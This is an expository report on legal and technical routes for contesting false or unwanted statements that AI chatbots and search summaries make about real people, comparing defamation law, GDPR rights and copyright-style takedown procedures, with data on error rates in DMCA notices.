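# Contesting What AI Systems Say About People: Evidence from Takedown Systems, Complaints and Technical Tests

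## How AI systems come to make statements about people, and what contesting them involves

Chatbots and AI-written search summaries answer questions about people, including people who have never used them. Some of the answers are false, and some are true but harmful or embarrassing. Contesting a statement means asking the company that runs the system (the provider) to correct it or stop producing it, or asking a regulator or court to make the provider do so. The person the statement describes (the subject) may want to remove a falsehood or hide something true, and the request can be worded the same way in either case. Any procedure for these requests has to handle both.

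In January 2023 a website called The Enlightened Mindset published an article about whether a robot had played Hagrid in the *Harry Potter* films. It quoted Dr. Reuben Binns, described as a professor of artificial intelligence at Cambridge, on why robots cannot convey emotion as human actors do. Binns does research AI, but he works at Oxford, his chair is in human-centred computing, and he never said the words attributed to him. When Futurism, a technology news site, asked him about the quotation that June, he replied that he more or less agreed with it. Most of the site's thousands of articles showed signs of machine writing, and Futurism found that some jumbled other academics' titles and credited them with books they had not written.

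Binns later wrote about his own case with the law professor Lilian Edwards. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) assume that ChatGPT produced the quotation but admit that they cannot prove it. Binns could see the published words, but not the prompt or the model behind them. Ara's *At the blacksmith's, an AI knife* describes a similar case, in which Steven Rosenbaum's book warning about AI included an invented quotation from the journalist Kara Swisher, apparently supplied by an AI system.

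### Where the statements come from

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Training on huge quantities of text adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next token is, given everything before it. Text from the web is full of real people, and the weights come to reflect patterns in it without anyone entering facts about people one by one. One such pattern is the frequent appearance of "Obama" after a mention of the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. In an example from Binns and Edwards, the model represents the surname Müller differently depending on whether "Thomas" or "Gerd" came earlier, which allows it to continue writing about the right footballer.

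The same process can produce plausible filler about someone with little text about them online. If the training data contain no Mia Müller, a model may still continue that name with "has lied", because texts about other Mias and other Müllers made those words more likely. Binns and Edwards are inclined to think that such a sentence refers to nobody, though a reader who knows a Mia Müller might think it is about her. European regulators and scholars also disagree about whether the model's weights themselves contain personal data. Because the software draws each token at random from a probability distribution, its answer to the same question can be true on one occasion and false on another.

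Many systems search before they answer. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, the software turns the user's question into a query, fetches pages from the web or a database, and has the model summarise them. The answer can be wrong because a page is wrong, because the summary is unfaithful, or because the model adds material from its weights. James Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges an error in the summary, but has not yet proved his claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain this claim.

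Users also supply statements about people in their prompts. Someone who pastes in an angry letter about a neighbour and asks for a summary will get back a tidier version of the letter's accusations, and someone who asks "why did the school dismiss her?" has already stated that it did. To reproduce such an answer, a provider needs the user's text, which the person the answer is about usually does not have.

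### Errors, and statements that are not errors

Some false statements, such as the Binns quotation, are invented. Binns and Edwards give more serious examples. In 2023, ChatGPT output attributed sexual harassment to the American law professor Jonathan Turley, with no apparent basis, and an imaginary embezzlement to a Georgia radio host named Walters. Other false statements come from confusing two people who share a name. An AI answer about Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert known as the "Aerospace Professor", included the acts of a convicted terrorist with the same name. The case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, fits neither category neatly. ChatGPT correctly linked him to a foreign bribery scandal but named him as a guilty party when he had been the whistleblower.

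A statement can also become outdated. An accurate report of someone's arrest becomes misleading if prosecutors later drop the case. A model's weights stay the same after training until the provider changes them, and a search may return the old report rather than the new one.

An AI system can also repeat a false source accurately. Futurism found that the Hagrid article still ranked near the top of some Bing searches after Google had apparently acted against the site. A chatbot that fetched the article and attributed the quotation to Binns would be summarising it correctly. His complaint would then be mainly against the website, because fixing one chatbot leaves the page in place for the next system that searches. Deleting the article would not change any model's weights, though.

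People may also want true statements removed, such as an old conviction, a surgeon's disciplinary record or a home address. There are good reasons to keep a home address out of a chatbot's answers, but also to let patients find a surgeon's disciplinary record. A provider cannot tell from the complaint alone whether a statement is false or just unwanted, because a person who wants a true statement removed has an incentive to call it false.

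### What a subject can ask for

*Correction* replaces the false claim with the true one, so that a question about Binns's employer brings back Oxford. Somebody has to establish the truth first. *Suppression* stops the system from giving the statement, and in its crudest form from giving any statement about the person. When the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff discovered that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, he asked OpenAI to erase his data. Binns and Edwards relate that the company responded with what Hanff took to be a filter on his name, which blocked answers to prompts that mentioned him. A filter like that removes the false death along with everything true, and it may catch other people who share the name. (Providers have several other technical ways of changing an answer, none of them fully reliable.)

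With a *note of dispute*, the provider keeps the statement but adds that its subject contests it, which suits a provider that cannot work out who is right. *Damages* are money that a court awards for harm already done. Binns and Edwards think that a person in Binns's position would care more about keeping the statement from reaching strangers in future than about damages, which might be minimal.

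Suppressing a fabricated statement does the public no harm as long as the block is narrow. But correction can't help the subject of a true statement, so a person who wants one removed will ask for suppression. Most of the risk of hiding information from the public therefore comes from suppression.

### Notice-and-takedown in copyright law

People have made requests of this kind under copyright law for more than two decades. Most other systems copy the procedure in section 512 of the US copyright statute (printed in full in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*), which dates from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Erickson and Kretschmer's 2021 review of the evidence describes the procedure's aim as supporting innovation by internet services while sharing the costs of detection and enforcement between those services and copyright owners.

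The bargain's central term is the *safe harbour*, under which a company that stores material for its users owes no damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions. It must register an agent to receive complaints and have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. It must either be unaware of the infringement or act quickly once it learns of it, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the power to control.

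Say a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's blog. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. She sends the hosting company a signed notice. It identifies her photograph, gives her contact details and includes enough information for the company to locate the copy, in practice a web address. She states that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. Only her claim to be acting for the copyright owner carries a penalty for perjury.
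2. The company removes the picture "expeditiously", a word to which the statute attaches no number of days. It does not have to decide whether she is right.
3. To protect itself against a claim from the blogger, the company promptly tells him about the removal. He can send a counter-notice, in which he states under penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. He must also give his name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
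4. The company passes the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the picture between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless she reports that she has gone to court to stop him.

So a blogger who is entirely in the right still has his picture offline for at least two working weeks. Other rules also favour removal. A company that takes material down in good faith and follows the steps above is protected from suit over the removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful, whereas a company that ignores a valid notice loses its safe harbour. To deter abuse, subsection (f) makes anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice liable for damages, including lawyers' fees, but it does not cover senders who are merely careless.

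Search engines have a similar safe harbour for links. But the steps for notifying a subscriber and restoring material cover only what a company stores for that subscriber, so section 512 has no procedure for restoring a page that a search engine has dropped from its results.

The European Union adopted a similar system in 2000, and Google applies the DMCA's formal requirements to complaints from every country. Erickson and Kretschmer report that Google had received more than five billion copyright delisting requests by June 2021. US law has no such system for false statements about people. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, whether or not anyone has complained. According to Binns and Edwards, most scholars think that neither section 230 nor the EU's rules for hosts would protect a provider when its own model has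 written the text.

### Rights under the GDPR

European data protection law covers any information about an identifiable living person, harmful or not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Even if nobody has complained, the controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify without delay any data that is inaccurate for the purposes of the processing.

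Under the right of access in Article 15 of the Regulation, people can ask whether a controller processes data about them and obtain a copy. If the data did not come from them, they can also obtain any available information about its source. Binns could use this right to ask OpenAI what data it holds on him and where it came from, which he could not discover from the website.

Article 16 of the Regulation gives people a right to rectification. They can have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a supplementary statement, which is similar to a note of dispute. Article 17 gives a right to erasure only on listed grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing was based, or the processing was unlawful. Inaccuracy is not a listed ground, so a person who wants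 a false statement erased must rely on one that is. The right to erasure also does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. This exception is the Regulation's main safeguard against the removal of true statements that the public has an interest in.

Under Article 18, a person who contests a fact can demand that the controller restrict its use of the data while it checks that fact, with exceptions for other people's rights and for important public interests. As in copyright, the disputed material can go out of use before anyone has decided the dispute.

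In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on proposed changes to the GDPR, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Their position would keep the current definition of personal data and simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

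### The parts of a defamation claim

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that tends to damage someone's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. *Publication* here means communication to somebody other than the subject, so a man who types his own name into a chatbot and reads a false statement about himself needs evidence that it also reached someone else to support a claim. A true statement does not support a claim, however damaging it is.

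England and the United States differ most over fault. Binns and Edwards explain that English libel law does not require it. Since 2013, however, the claimant has had to show serious harm. In the US, the Supreme Court has made fault a constitutional requirement. After *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person must generally prove at least *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care over the truth. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, public officials and public figures must prove *actual malice*. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, with or without spite.

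It is hard to say who knew a statement was false when software wrote it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses one unusual theory for proving actual malice, from the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. A simpler approach is to report the statement to the company, which can less easily plead ignorance once its staff have read the report. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene's amended complaint relies on the allegation that the false summaries continued long after he had reported them. Notifying the company can therefore matter in a defamation case even where no statute sets out a procedure for it.

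### Stored files and answers not yet generated

A copyright notice identifies a stored file, which has an address and is the same for everyone who opens it, and the host can remove that copy by deleting it. Someone who sends a notice about a model is reporting an answer that appeared once, to one user, and is asking the provider to control answers the model has not yet generated.

In 2009, an English court faced an early form of this problem in *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica*, a case about defamatory snippets in Google's search results. Mr Justice Eady reasoned that Google could block a particular web address but "cannot merely press a button" to keep the words from ever appearing in a snippet again. He held that Google was not a publisher of the snippets, even after being notified of them. Binns and Edwards consider the ruling a questionable precedent today, partly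 because courts have become less willing to treat automation as an excuse. But they agree that OpenAI would struggle to guarantee that the offending words never recur.

They explain the difficulty by comparing a language model with a lookup table, a database that returns a fixed response to each query. The database's owner can run every possible query, find the ones that return a person's data and edit those entries. But a language model accepts any text as input. Small changes in wording can lead to quite different answers, and because tokens are chosen randomly, answers can vary even when the wording stays the same, so no provider can check every case.

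Suppose a model gives a false answer about someone in 5% of replies to a certain question, and each reply is independent of the others. A reviewer who asks the question 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing the false answer, and might reject an honest complaint as unfounded. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer must ask 59 times, and that tests only one phrasing of the question. For the same reason, 20 replies in a row without the false answer are weak evidence that a repair has worked.

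Two steps of the section 512 procedure therefore have no ready equivalent for generated answers. In the notice, the complainant has no web address to give, and the nearest substitute is a record of the prompt, the answer, the date and the version of the system. There is also no uploader to send a counter-notice. Copyright law relies on uploaders to object to wrongful removals, since they know what was removed and want it back. If a provider agrees to suppress a surgeon's disciplinary record, the people with a reason to object are patients who have not yet asked about the surgeon.

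## Proposals and laws that let people demand correction or removal

Since 2023, legal scholars have proposed several procedures for people whom AI systems describe inaccurately. Most begin with a complaint to the provider, as copyright takedown does, but they differ on what the complainant must prove and what should happen if the provider ignores the complaint. Legislators have adapted the copyright model to a related problem, intimate or faked images of real people.

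### Notice-and-blocking

US defamation law may already push AI companies to run a complaints procedure, even though no statute sets one out. In *Large Libel Models?*, the UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh (2023) tentatively argues this from the actual malice standard, which public figures have to meet. When engineers design a chatbot, nobody at the company knows what it will output about a particular person, so nobody is knowingly publishing a falsehood. But if the company is notified of a specific fabrication and refuses to act, it might be acting with actual malice. To avoid liability, it would need a "notice-and-blocking" system, which Volokh compares loosely to copyright takedown.

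*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft serialised on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how a company could block a false allegation after a complaint. In its example, an AI program has described a federal prosecution of a man called R.R. The prosecution appears in no record, and the program supplied quotations that the named publications never printed. After R.R. tells the company, an employee searches Google and a news database, finds nothing, and adds the allegation to a table of assertions that the program must not output. Filtering software outside the model then checks each answer against the table and deletes any match. The company writes this code once and adds a row for each later complaint. If the company doesn't act fairly promptly and the program keeps repeating the allegation, R.R. can sue for knowing or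 reckless falsehood. The company can defeat that claim by taking reasonable steps to block the allegation, even if the filter sometimes fails.

Blocking is a heavier duty than takedown because the company has to keep catching the allegation in new answers. Copyright lawyers call this kind of duty *staydown*. The Volokh Conspiracy draft concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some rewordings of the libel. It treats deliberate evasion of the filter as a minor problem, because few people will try it and they will know that the result is unreliable. Most of the damage, it argues, comes from people who just ask about R.R. The draft would also make the company prove that filtering is impracticable. It argues that a company whose model can score near the 90th percentile on the bar exam can probably check whether an answer links a certain name to an embezzlement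 conviction.

He is inclined to think, however, that the company shouldn't have to investigate when a program accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes the source. It would have to act on inventions that a quick search can expose. Under this rule, a surgeon who denied a disciplinary finding could not get the answer corrected if the medical board's own page supported it. It is less clear how the rule would apply to Binns's complaint about a chatbot that retrieved the Hagrid article, because the false quotation does exist online, but on a site that few people would call credible.

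Even a company with no duty to block output about a person has little reason to refuse. Adding an entry to a blocklist takes less work than checking whether a complaint is true, and hardly anyone could sue over a fact missing from an answer. *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that companies facing unpredictable juries will err towards limiting output that names real people, which would also deprive users of accurate information. The cost of lawyers and insurance would fall hardest on new companies.

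In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a US appeals court rejected liability after notice partly because it would encourage this kind of caution. The legal scholar Michael Goodyear quotes the court's worry that such liability would reinforce providers' incentives to restrict speech. In that case, bulletin-board messages advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing gave the home telephone number of a man named Zeran, who received death threats and accused AOL of taking too long to remove the messages. Section 230 protected AOL even if it had known that they were defamatory. But the outcome is also a fair argument for liability after notice, since Zeran had no claim against the company best able to stop the messages.

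A rule that only requires companies to act once they know about a problem leaves them to decide most of the procedure. Trademark law has worked this way since an appeals court's decision in *Tiffany v. eBay*. Goodyear examined the trademark policies of 45 large platforms and found that most borrowed the six elements of a copyright notice, but together they asked for 39 different pieces of information. Fewer than half publicly offered a counter-notice procedure. An AI company has no uploaders to demand such a procedure, so there is even less reason to expect it to offer an appeal voluntarily.

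### Proof of harm

John Goldberg, a torts scholar, reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship. He found most of it persuasive but thought that AI companies had less to fear than its author supposed. He contrasts two private individuals. One can prove that an employer rejected her application because an AI query returned a made-up, defamatory claim about her, and her case looks strong. The other hears from a friend that a certain question produces a libel about him, but he doesn't know which of his neighbours or colleagues have seen it, so he would struggle to prove that it caused him any loss. A prominent warning to check the program's answers wouldn't defeat his claim outright, but it might make a judge sceptical that anyone had relied on them.

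Most people who discover a false answer about themselves are probably in the second position, because the conversations in which others saw it are private. If so, a company has little to fear from their notices. Copyright notices are more forceful partly because the statute allows penalties without proof of loss. Goldberg's objection therefore applies to notices as well as damages. A company that expects to pay nothing may ignore an honest complaint. There is also a risk that a company will grant a dishonest complaint because blocking the answer is easy.

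Goldberg also expected politics to favour the companies. He notes that a hint of liability for internet services in 1995 was enough to bring about section 230, and that the AI industry might win similar protection after a few expensive judgments. He thought it more reasonable to fear "too little" liability than too much. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers whether such immunity could be justified because an AI answer is only a first stab at research, like a tip that police will investigate. It rejects the comparison because many users stop at the first answer. A patient who reads a false report of malpractice will usually pick another doctor rather than check it, and enough of these decisions could ruin a practice.

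In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose a way to supply the missing evidence. They consider some hallucinations unavoidable in reasoning models, and occasionally even desirable, and want defamation law to allow for them. In return, providers would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time, so that a claimant could show who had received the false answer. A provider that did both would be treated as a distributor of information. Users who carelessly spread the falsehood would be held responsible much as an incompetent journalist is.

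Notice would matter again if AI companies were treated as distributors. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) compares distributors with bookshops and libraries, and a bookshop becomes liable once it knows or has reason to know that a book it stocks is defamatory. A person described by an AI system could then send the company a notice and, if the company ignored it, use the records to prove harm. Keeping those records would mean storing what people have asked about one another, which is itself sensitive. A woman checking a former partner's convictions would not want him to learn of it through a lawsuit, so a court would need to conceal the identities of people in the records.

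Notice also matters in English law. Binns and Edwards recount that in *Tamiz v Google*, the Court of Appeal held that a company hosting a blog could become a publisher of libels on it after receiving notice. A 1996 defence protects people who took reasonable care and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory statement. Binns and Edwards doubt that an AI provider could rely on this defence, because every provider knows that its models hallucinate. In the US, by contrast, a Georgia court held in the Walters case that general awareness of hallucinations did not amount to actual malice.

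### Judging the design

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) objects that if notice of an error can establish fault, a company can protect itself by knowing less about its system's errors. A provider with no channel for human feedback might escape liability, while one that used feedback to correct false answers would create evidence that it knew about them. Probably because Lemley writes about trade secrets law, ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false statement that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

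Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI-generated defamation and ask whether the provider had designed its system using standard practices for reducing the risk of false speech. A company that followed recognised best practices would have a safe harbour. These practices might include tighter limits on sensitive subjects, and using retrieval rather than pure generation when a search engine claims to report what is on the web. They might also include notice-and-takedown for persistent errors, though Henderson and colleagues are cautious about this because most chatbot answers leave nothing to take down. They also want safeguards against people who use unsupported defamation claims to get truthful content removed. Heavier liability without such care could produce systems that say only nice things about people, and could conceal true information about a sexual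 predator.

The change would reduce the incentive to avoid complaints, but it would help some subjects less than notice-and-blocking. Someone defamed by a well-designed system would have no claim for the first false answer and would depend on whatever notice procedure the best practices contained. The proposal also leaves open whether courts or regulators would write those practices. There is also disagreement about how far the Constitution protects AI output. The Volokh Conspiracy draft starts from the view that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*, because the output is the company's attempt to inform readers. Henderson and colleagues think that the constitutional limits on defamation apply less well to software that has no state of mind. If courts take the first view, a legislature could not simply abolish the actual malice requirement for chatbots.

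A more restrictive version comes from Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, writing in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). Unlike most scholars, he reads section 230 as protecting AI providers in ordinary cases. They would lose that protection for a particular statement only if the claimant met five conditions:

- The model made up a concrete factual allegation that cannot reasonably be traced to any source.
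- The user did not ask for the allegation or supply it in the prompt.
- The provider received a notice giving the exact prompt and answer, and explaining why the claim was false and defamatory.
- The claimant suffered actual reputational or economic harm.
- The provider then failed to remove, correct or otherwise mitigate the falsehood within a reasonable time, which would depend on its size and on what was technically feasible.

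Purnell wants to keep people from engineering a libel and then suing over it, and the second condition does exclude someone who asks a chatbot to invent a scandal. Some prompts are harder to classify. Henderson and colleagues imagine a user who asks for factual support for the argument that a man named Brian Lee committed a robbery on a certain night. The user may want fiction, or may believe the accusation and want evidence. Purnell's rule would release the provider either way, because the accusation was in the prompt.

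The first condition would exclude more people than it seems to. An AI answer attributed to Jeffrey Battle the crimes of another man with the same name. Each half of the answer could be traced to a source, and only the combination was false. Brian Hood was connected to the bribery scandal, but as the whistleblower. It is unclear whether either man could show an untraceable fabrication, and Purnell admits that the question is hard when a model blends knowledge with inference. Claimants would also have to prove actual harm, which Goldberg expects to defeat many claims, so few people would meet all five conditions. The rule would therefore give providers little reason to suppress any statement, true or false.

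### Data protection instead of libel

Binns and Edwards think data protection law suits ordinary people better than libel. Libel rules differ greatly between countries, a case against a new technology is expensive and uncertain, and most of the big providers are in the US, where claimants have the hardest time. The rights to rectification and erasure let people demand correction or deletion of the data itself rather than damages, without having to prove that anybody thought less of them. An independent regulator can also take up a complaint free of charge.

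The provider must report what it has done about a request within a month, but can extend this deadline by two months for complex or numerous requests. If it refuses, the person can go to court or complain to a regulator, which can order compliance and impose a fine. The provider makes the first decision on whether the exception for freedom of expression applies, and the people who would lose access to the information have no part in that decision.

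Binns and Edwards have their own doubts about this route. The techniques for changing what a model has learned were immature when they wrote, and might not cope with large numbers of requests. Providers preferred filters, which Binns and Edwards consider an inadequate remedy. For cases where a provider cannot satisfy every request without seriously damaging its model, they suggest a proportionality test that gives priority to the gravest violations and the most harmful falsehoods. The invented quotation attributed to Binns might get low priority under this test, because he more or less agreed with it.

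Their deeper objection is that an individual right does little for the accuracy of information in general. Somebody has to notice each falsehood and complain, while errors can spread into encyclopedias and the training data of later models. They would add a public duty on providers, and on companies that build products with the models, to take reasonable care against hallucinations. This duty is close to the design standard of Henderson and colleagues, although that American proposal would operate through private suits. They acknowledge that the duty could conflict with individual rights, for example if repeated retraining to satisfy complainants used a great deal of energy.

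### Intimate images and digital likenesses

Congress has gone furthest with intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of people, including fakes, without their consent. It also created a removal procedure for platforms, which took effect a year after the criminal provisions (National Law Review). The person in the image, or somebody authorised to act for them, sends the platform a request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform must then remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours. FTC (2026) guidance recommends numbering each request so that the person can track it.

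The duty applies to websites and apps that provide a forum for material from users, as the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing it on 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 for each violation. In an FTC (2026) announcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made the supporters' case that "in the age of AI, anyone can be targeted" and that the Act protects people, particularly children, from exploitation and extortion.

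The agency began by sending warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which offer software for making fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letter, the FTC objected to the lack of any process for requesting removal, but it did not formally find that a site had broken the law. In a criminal case, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison that September. His crimes included threats of violence to numerous victims as well as real and AI-generated sexual images, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for violating the Act alone.

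The Act has no counter-notice procedure or penalty for false requests, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. A platform that has two days to decide and risks a fine will usually remove the image. Wrongly removing an image does less harm than wrongly removing most statements, because the public rarely needs to see an intimate picture of anyone. The platform also doesn't need to establish whether the picture is genuine, since the Act covers both real and fake images. A complaint about a chatbot's answer, by contrast, usually depends on whether the claim is true, which no reviewer could reliably determine in 48 hours. Software can also find identical copies of a picture far more easily than it can find every rewording of an accusation.

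The NO FAKES bill would go beyond intimate images to cover unauthorised digital replicas of people. Its supporters want to protect performers and others from AI imitations that could replace or defame them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, called it one of the most pernicious proposals of its kind in January 2025. Under the text the EFF criticised, a platform would avoid liability by removing every instance of a replica after a notice. If it ignored the notice, it would owe $5,000 for each copy made, transmitted or displayed, and it could also be liable for links. The penalty would be capped at $1 million if the platform proved in court that it had reasonably believed the material was lawful. Because 200 copies would be enough to reach that cap, a site on which thousands of people had viewed a video could still owe the full $1 million. The bill's sponsors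 introduced a revised version in April 2025.

The EFF objected most strongly to how NO FAKES would treat speakers whose material a platform wrongly removes. Under copyright law, once the speaker sends a counter-notice, the complainant has to sue to keep the material down. NO FAKES would instead give the speaker 14 days to go to court, which a film studio can manage more easily than an activist or an amateur journalist. To recover damages for a false notice, the speaker would also have to prove that the sender knew it was false. Some courts have read the similar copyright provision to excuse a sender who sincerely but unreasonably believed the notice was accurate. The EFF wants an objective test and a counter-notice procedure closer to the copyright one. It argues that these protections matter more for replicas than for copyright, because a platform would find it even harder to tell whether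 a notice was false.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to the country's copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, and seek compensation. The proposal exempted parody and satire. Like the American measures, it deals with imitations of a person, so it would not cover written falsehoods about them.

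### The procedures compared

The table includes copyright takedown as a baseline. The NO FAKES entry describes the text the EFF criticised in January 2025, and the Danish entry describes the 2025 proposal.

| Procedure | Who may use it | What they must show | What the provider must do, and when | If it does not | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright takedown (section 512) | Copyright owner or agent | Where the copy is; good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised | Remove it expeditiously; after a counter-notice, restore it in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | Loses its safe harbour | Counter-notice; damages for knowing misrepresentation |
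| Notice-and-blocking (Volokh) | Subject of the statement | A specific invention that a search can expose | Take reasonable steps to block it, fairly promptly | Liability for knowing or reckless falsehood | No duty to investigate genuine disputes about a source |
| Design standard (Henderson and colleagues) | Subject, through a lawsuit | A defamatory falsehood from a system not built to standard practices | Follow best practices, perhaps including a response to notices of persistent errors; no fixed time | Loses its safe harbour | Safeguards wanted but not specified |
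| Warnings and records (Lidsky and Daves) | Subject, through a lawsuit | Reputational harm, with help from search records | Warn users; keep records for a limited time | Loses distributor status | Legal allowance for inevitable errors |
| Five conditions (James Madison Institute) | Subject of the statement | Untraceable fabrication, no prompting by the user, detailed notice, actual harm | Remove, correct or mitigate it within a reasonable time | Loses section 230 protection for that statement | The narrow conditions themselves |
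| GDPR rights | Any living person whom the data concern | Inaccuracy for rectification; a listed ground for erasure | Act without undue delay; reply within one month, extendable by two | Regulator's order or fine; court action | Freedom-of-expression exception to erasure |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Person in the image or a representative | Good-faith statement that publication of an intimate image was not consensual | Remove it and known identical copies within 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation | No counter-notice; no penalty for false requests |
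| NO FAKES bill | Person imitated or another rights holder | An unauthorised digital replica | Remove all instances after notice | $5,000 per copy; $1 million cap if it reasonably believed the material lawful | Speaker must sue within 14 days; damages for knowingly false notices |
| Danish proposal | Person imitated | A realistic digital imitation shared without consent | Remove it on demand | Compensation | Exemption for parody and satire |

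## Error rates in archives of copyright notices

Usually only the sender and the company that receives a copyright notice see it, so outsiders cannot check how many notices are wrong. The main exception is Lumen, formerly Chilling Effects, a public archive at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Google began contributing notices in 2002, and a few other companies, including Twitter, have done so since. Researchers take notices from the archive and code them by hand. A coder reads the claim, opens the link the sender wants removed, compares its content with the work the sender is trying to protect, and records any defects.

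A trained reviewer can be confident that a notice is wrong if its link to a supposedly pirated song leads to a feature film. Most defects are less clear, so researchers count *questionable* notices, meaning those that a reviewer finds doubtful on their face, though a court might still uphold some of them.

### The first count

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter coded all 876 notices that reached the archive between January 2002 and August 2005, and published the results in 2006. In *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2005) called a working version of their paper the first empirical study of section 512 notices he knew of.

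The summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that nearly 10% of the notices failed to meet the statute's requirements, and that the copyright claim itself was doubtful in 31%. Some of the doubtful claims targeted possible *fair use*, the US rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching. Others were for material that copyright protects weakly or not at all.

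An early critic complained in *More Statistics* (Scrivener's Error, 2005) that the executive summary listed categories like these without saying how much they overlapped. *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) reports that 37% of the notices had at least one of the two kinds of flaw. That is slightly less than the sum of the two shares, presumably because some notices had both.

According to the summary that Copycense (2005) reprinted, businesses targeting apparent competitors sent 57% of the notices that asked Google to remove links. Many senders therefore had something to gain from a removal besides protecting their work. This doesn't show that their notices were false, since a competitor may well have copied a product page.

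### From hundreds of notices to billions of requests

In the 2006 study, copyright owners or their lawyers sent nearly all the search notices themselves, and film and music companies sent only 3% of them. The entertainment industry later hired specialist firms whose software looks for copies and generates notices. From 2011, Google let frequent senders with a good record submit in bulk through its Trusted Copyright Removal Program. A single notice could then contain thousands of *requests*, each to remove one web address.

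Seng counted about 120,000 notices to Google in the archive for 2011, containing 3.8 million requests, and 1.25 million notices for 2015, containing 565 million requests. The volume began to fall around 2017, partly because Google had made pirate sites less visible in its results, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Asked to Remove 10 Billion “Pirate” Search Results*. By late 2024 it had climbed again, to about 2.5 billion requests a year.

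TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google processed more than five billion web addresses reported in copyright notices in 2025, close to 10,000 a minute. One company, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported over 3.2 billion of them. Google removed about 54% of the reported addresses. Another 8% were repeats, and Google declined to act on roughly 3%. The remaining 35% were not yet in its index, and Google put them on a blocklist to keep them out of future results. Blocking an address before it has ever been shown is close to what the subject of an AI answer asks for, though a web address is easier to match than a reworded accusation.

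### Automated requests to web search

For their 2016 report, Urban and colleagues obtained the archive's unredacted notices for May to October 2013. These contained 108,331,663 requests, 99.8% of which went to Google's main web search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and coded them with a team of Berkeley law students. The students worked from a detailed handbook, and the researchers regularly checked that different coders gave the same answers.

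All of the sampled requests appeared to be automated. Agents acting for copyright owners sent 91.8% of them, mostly on behalf of the music, pornography, film and television industries. The coders found clear reasons to doubt 28.4% of the requests, which would amount to about 30 million over the six months. Some requests had more than one of the following defects:

- **Unclear target (10.6%).** The coders had difficulty telling which material the sender wanted removed. Typically the address led to a page of search results or a list of many files.
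- **Unidentified work (4.6%).** The sender did not say what the target had copied. The coders applied this label sparingly, and accepted even a vague description with a link to a list of thousands of titles.
- **Possible fair use (7.3%).** The target was, for example, a remix, a cover version or a short extract. The coders looked for features that would help a fair use defence, without deciding whether it would succeed.
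- **Wrong kind of complaint (2.3%).** The sender's real concern was something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

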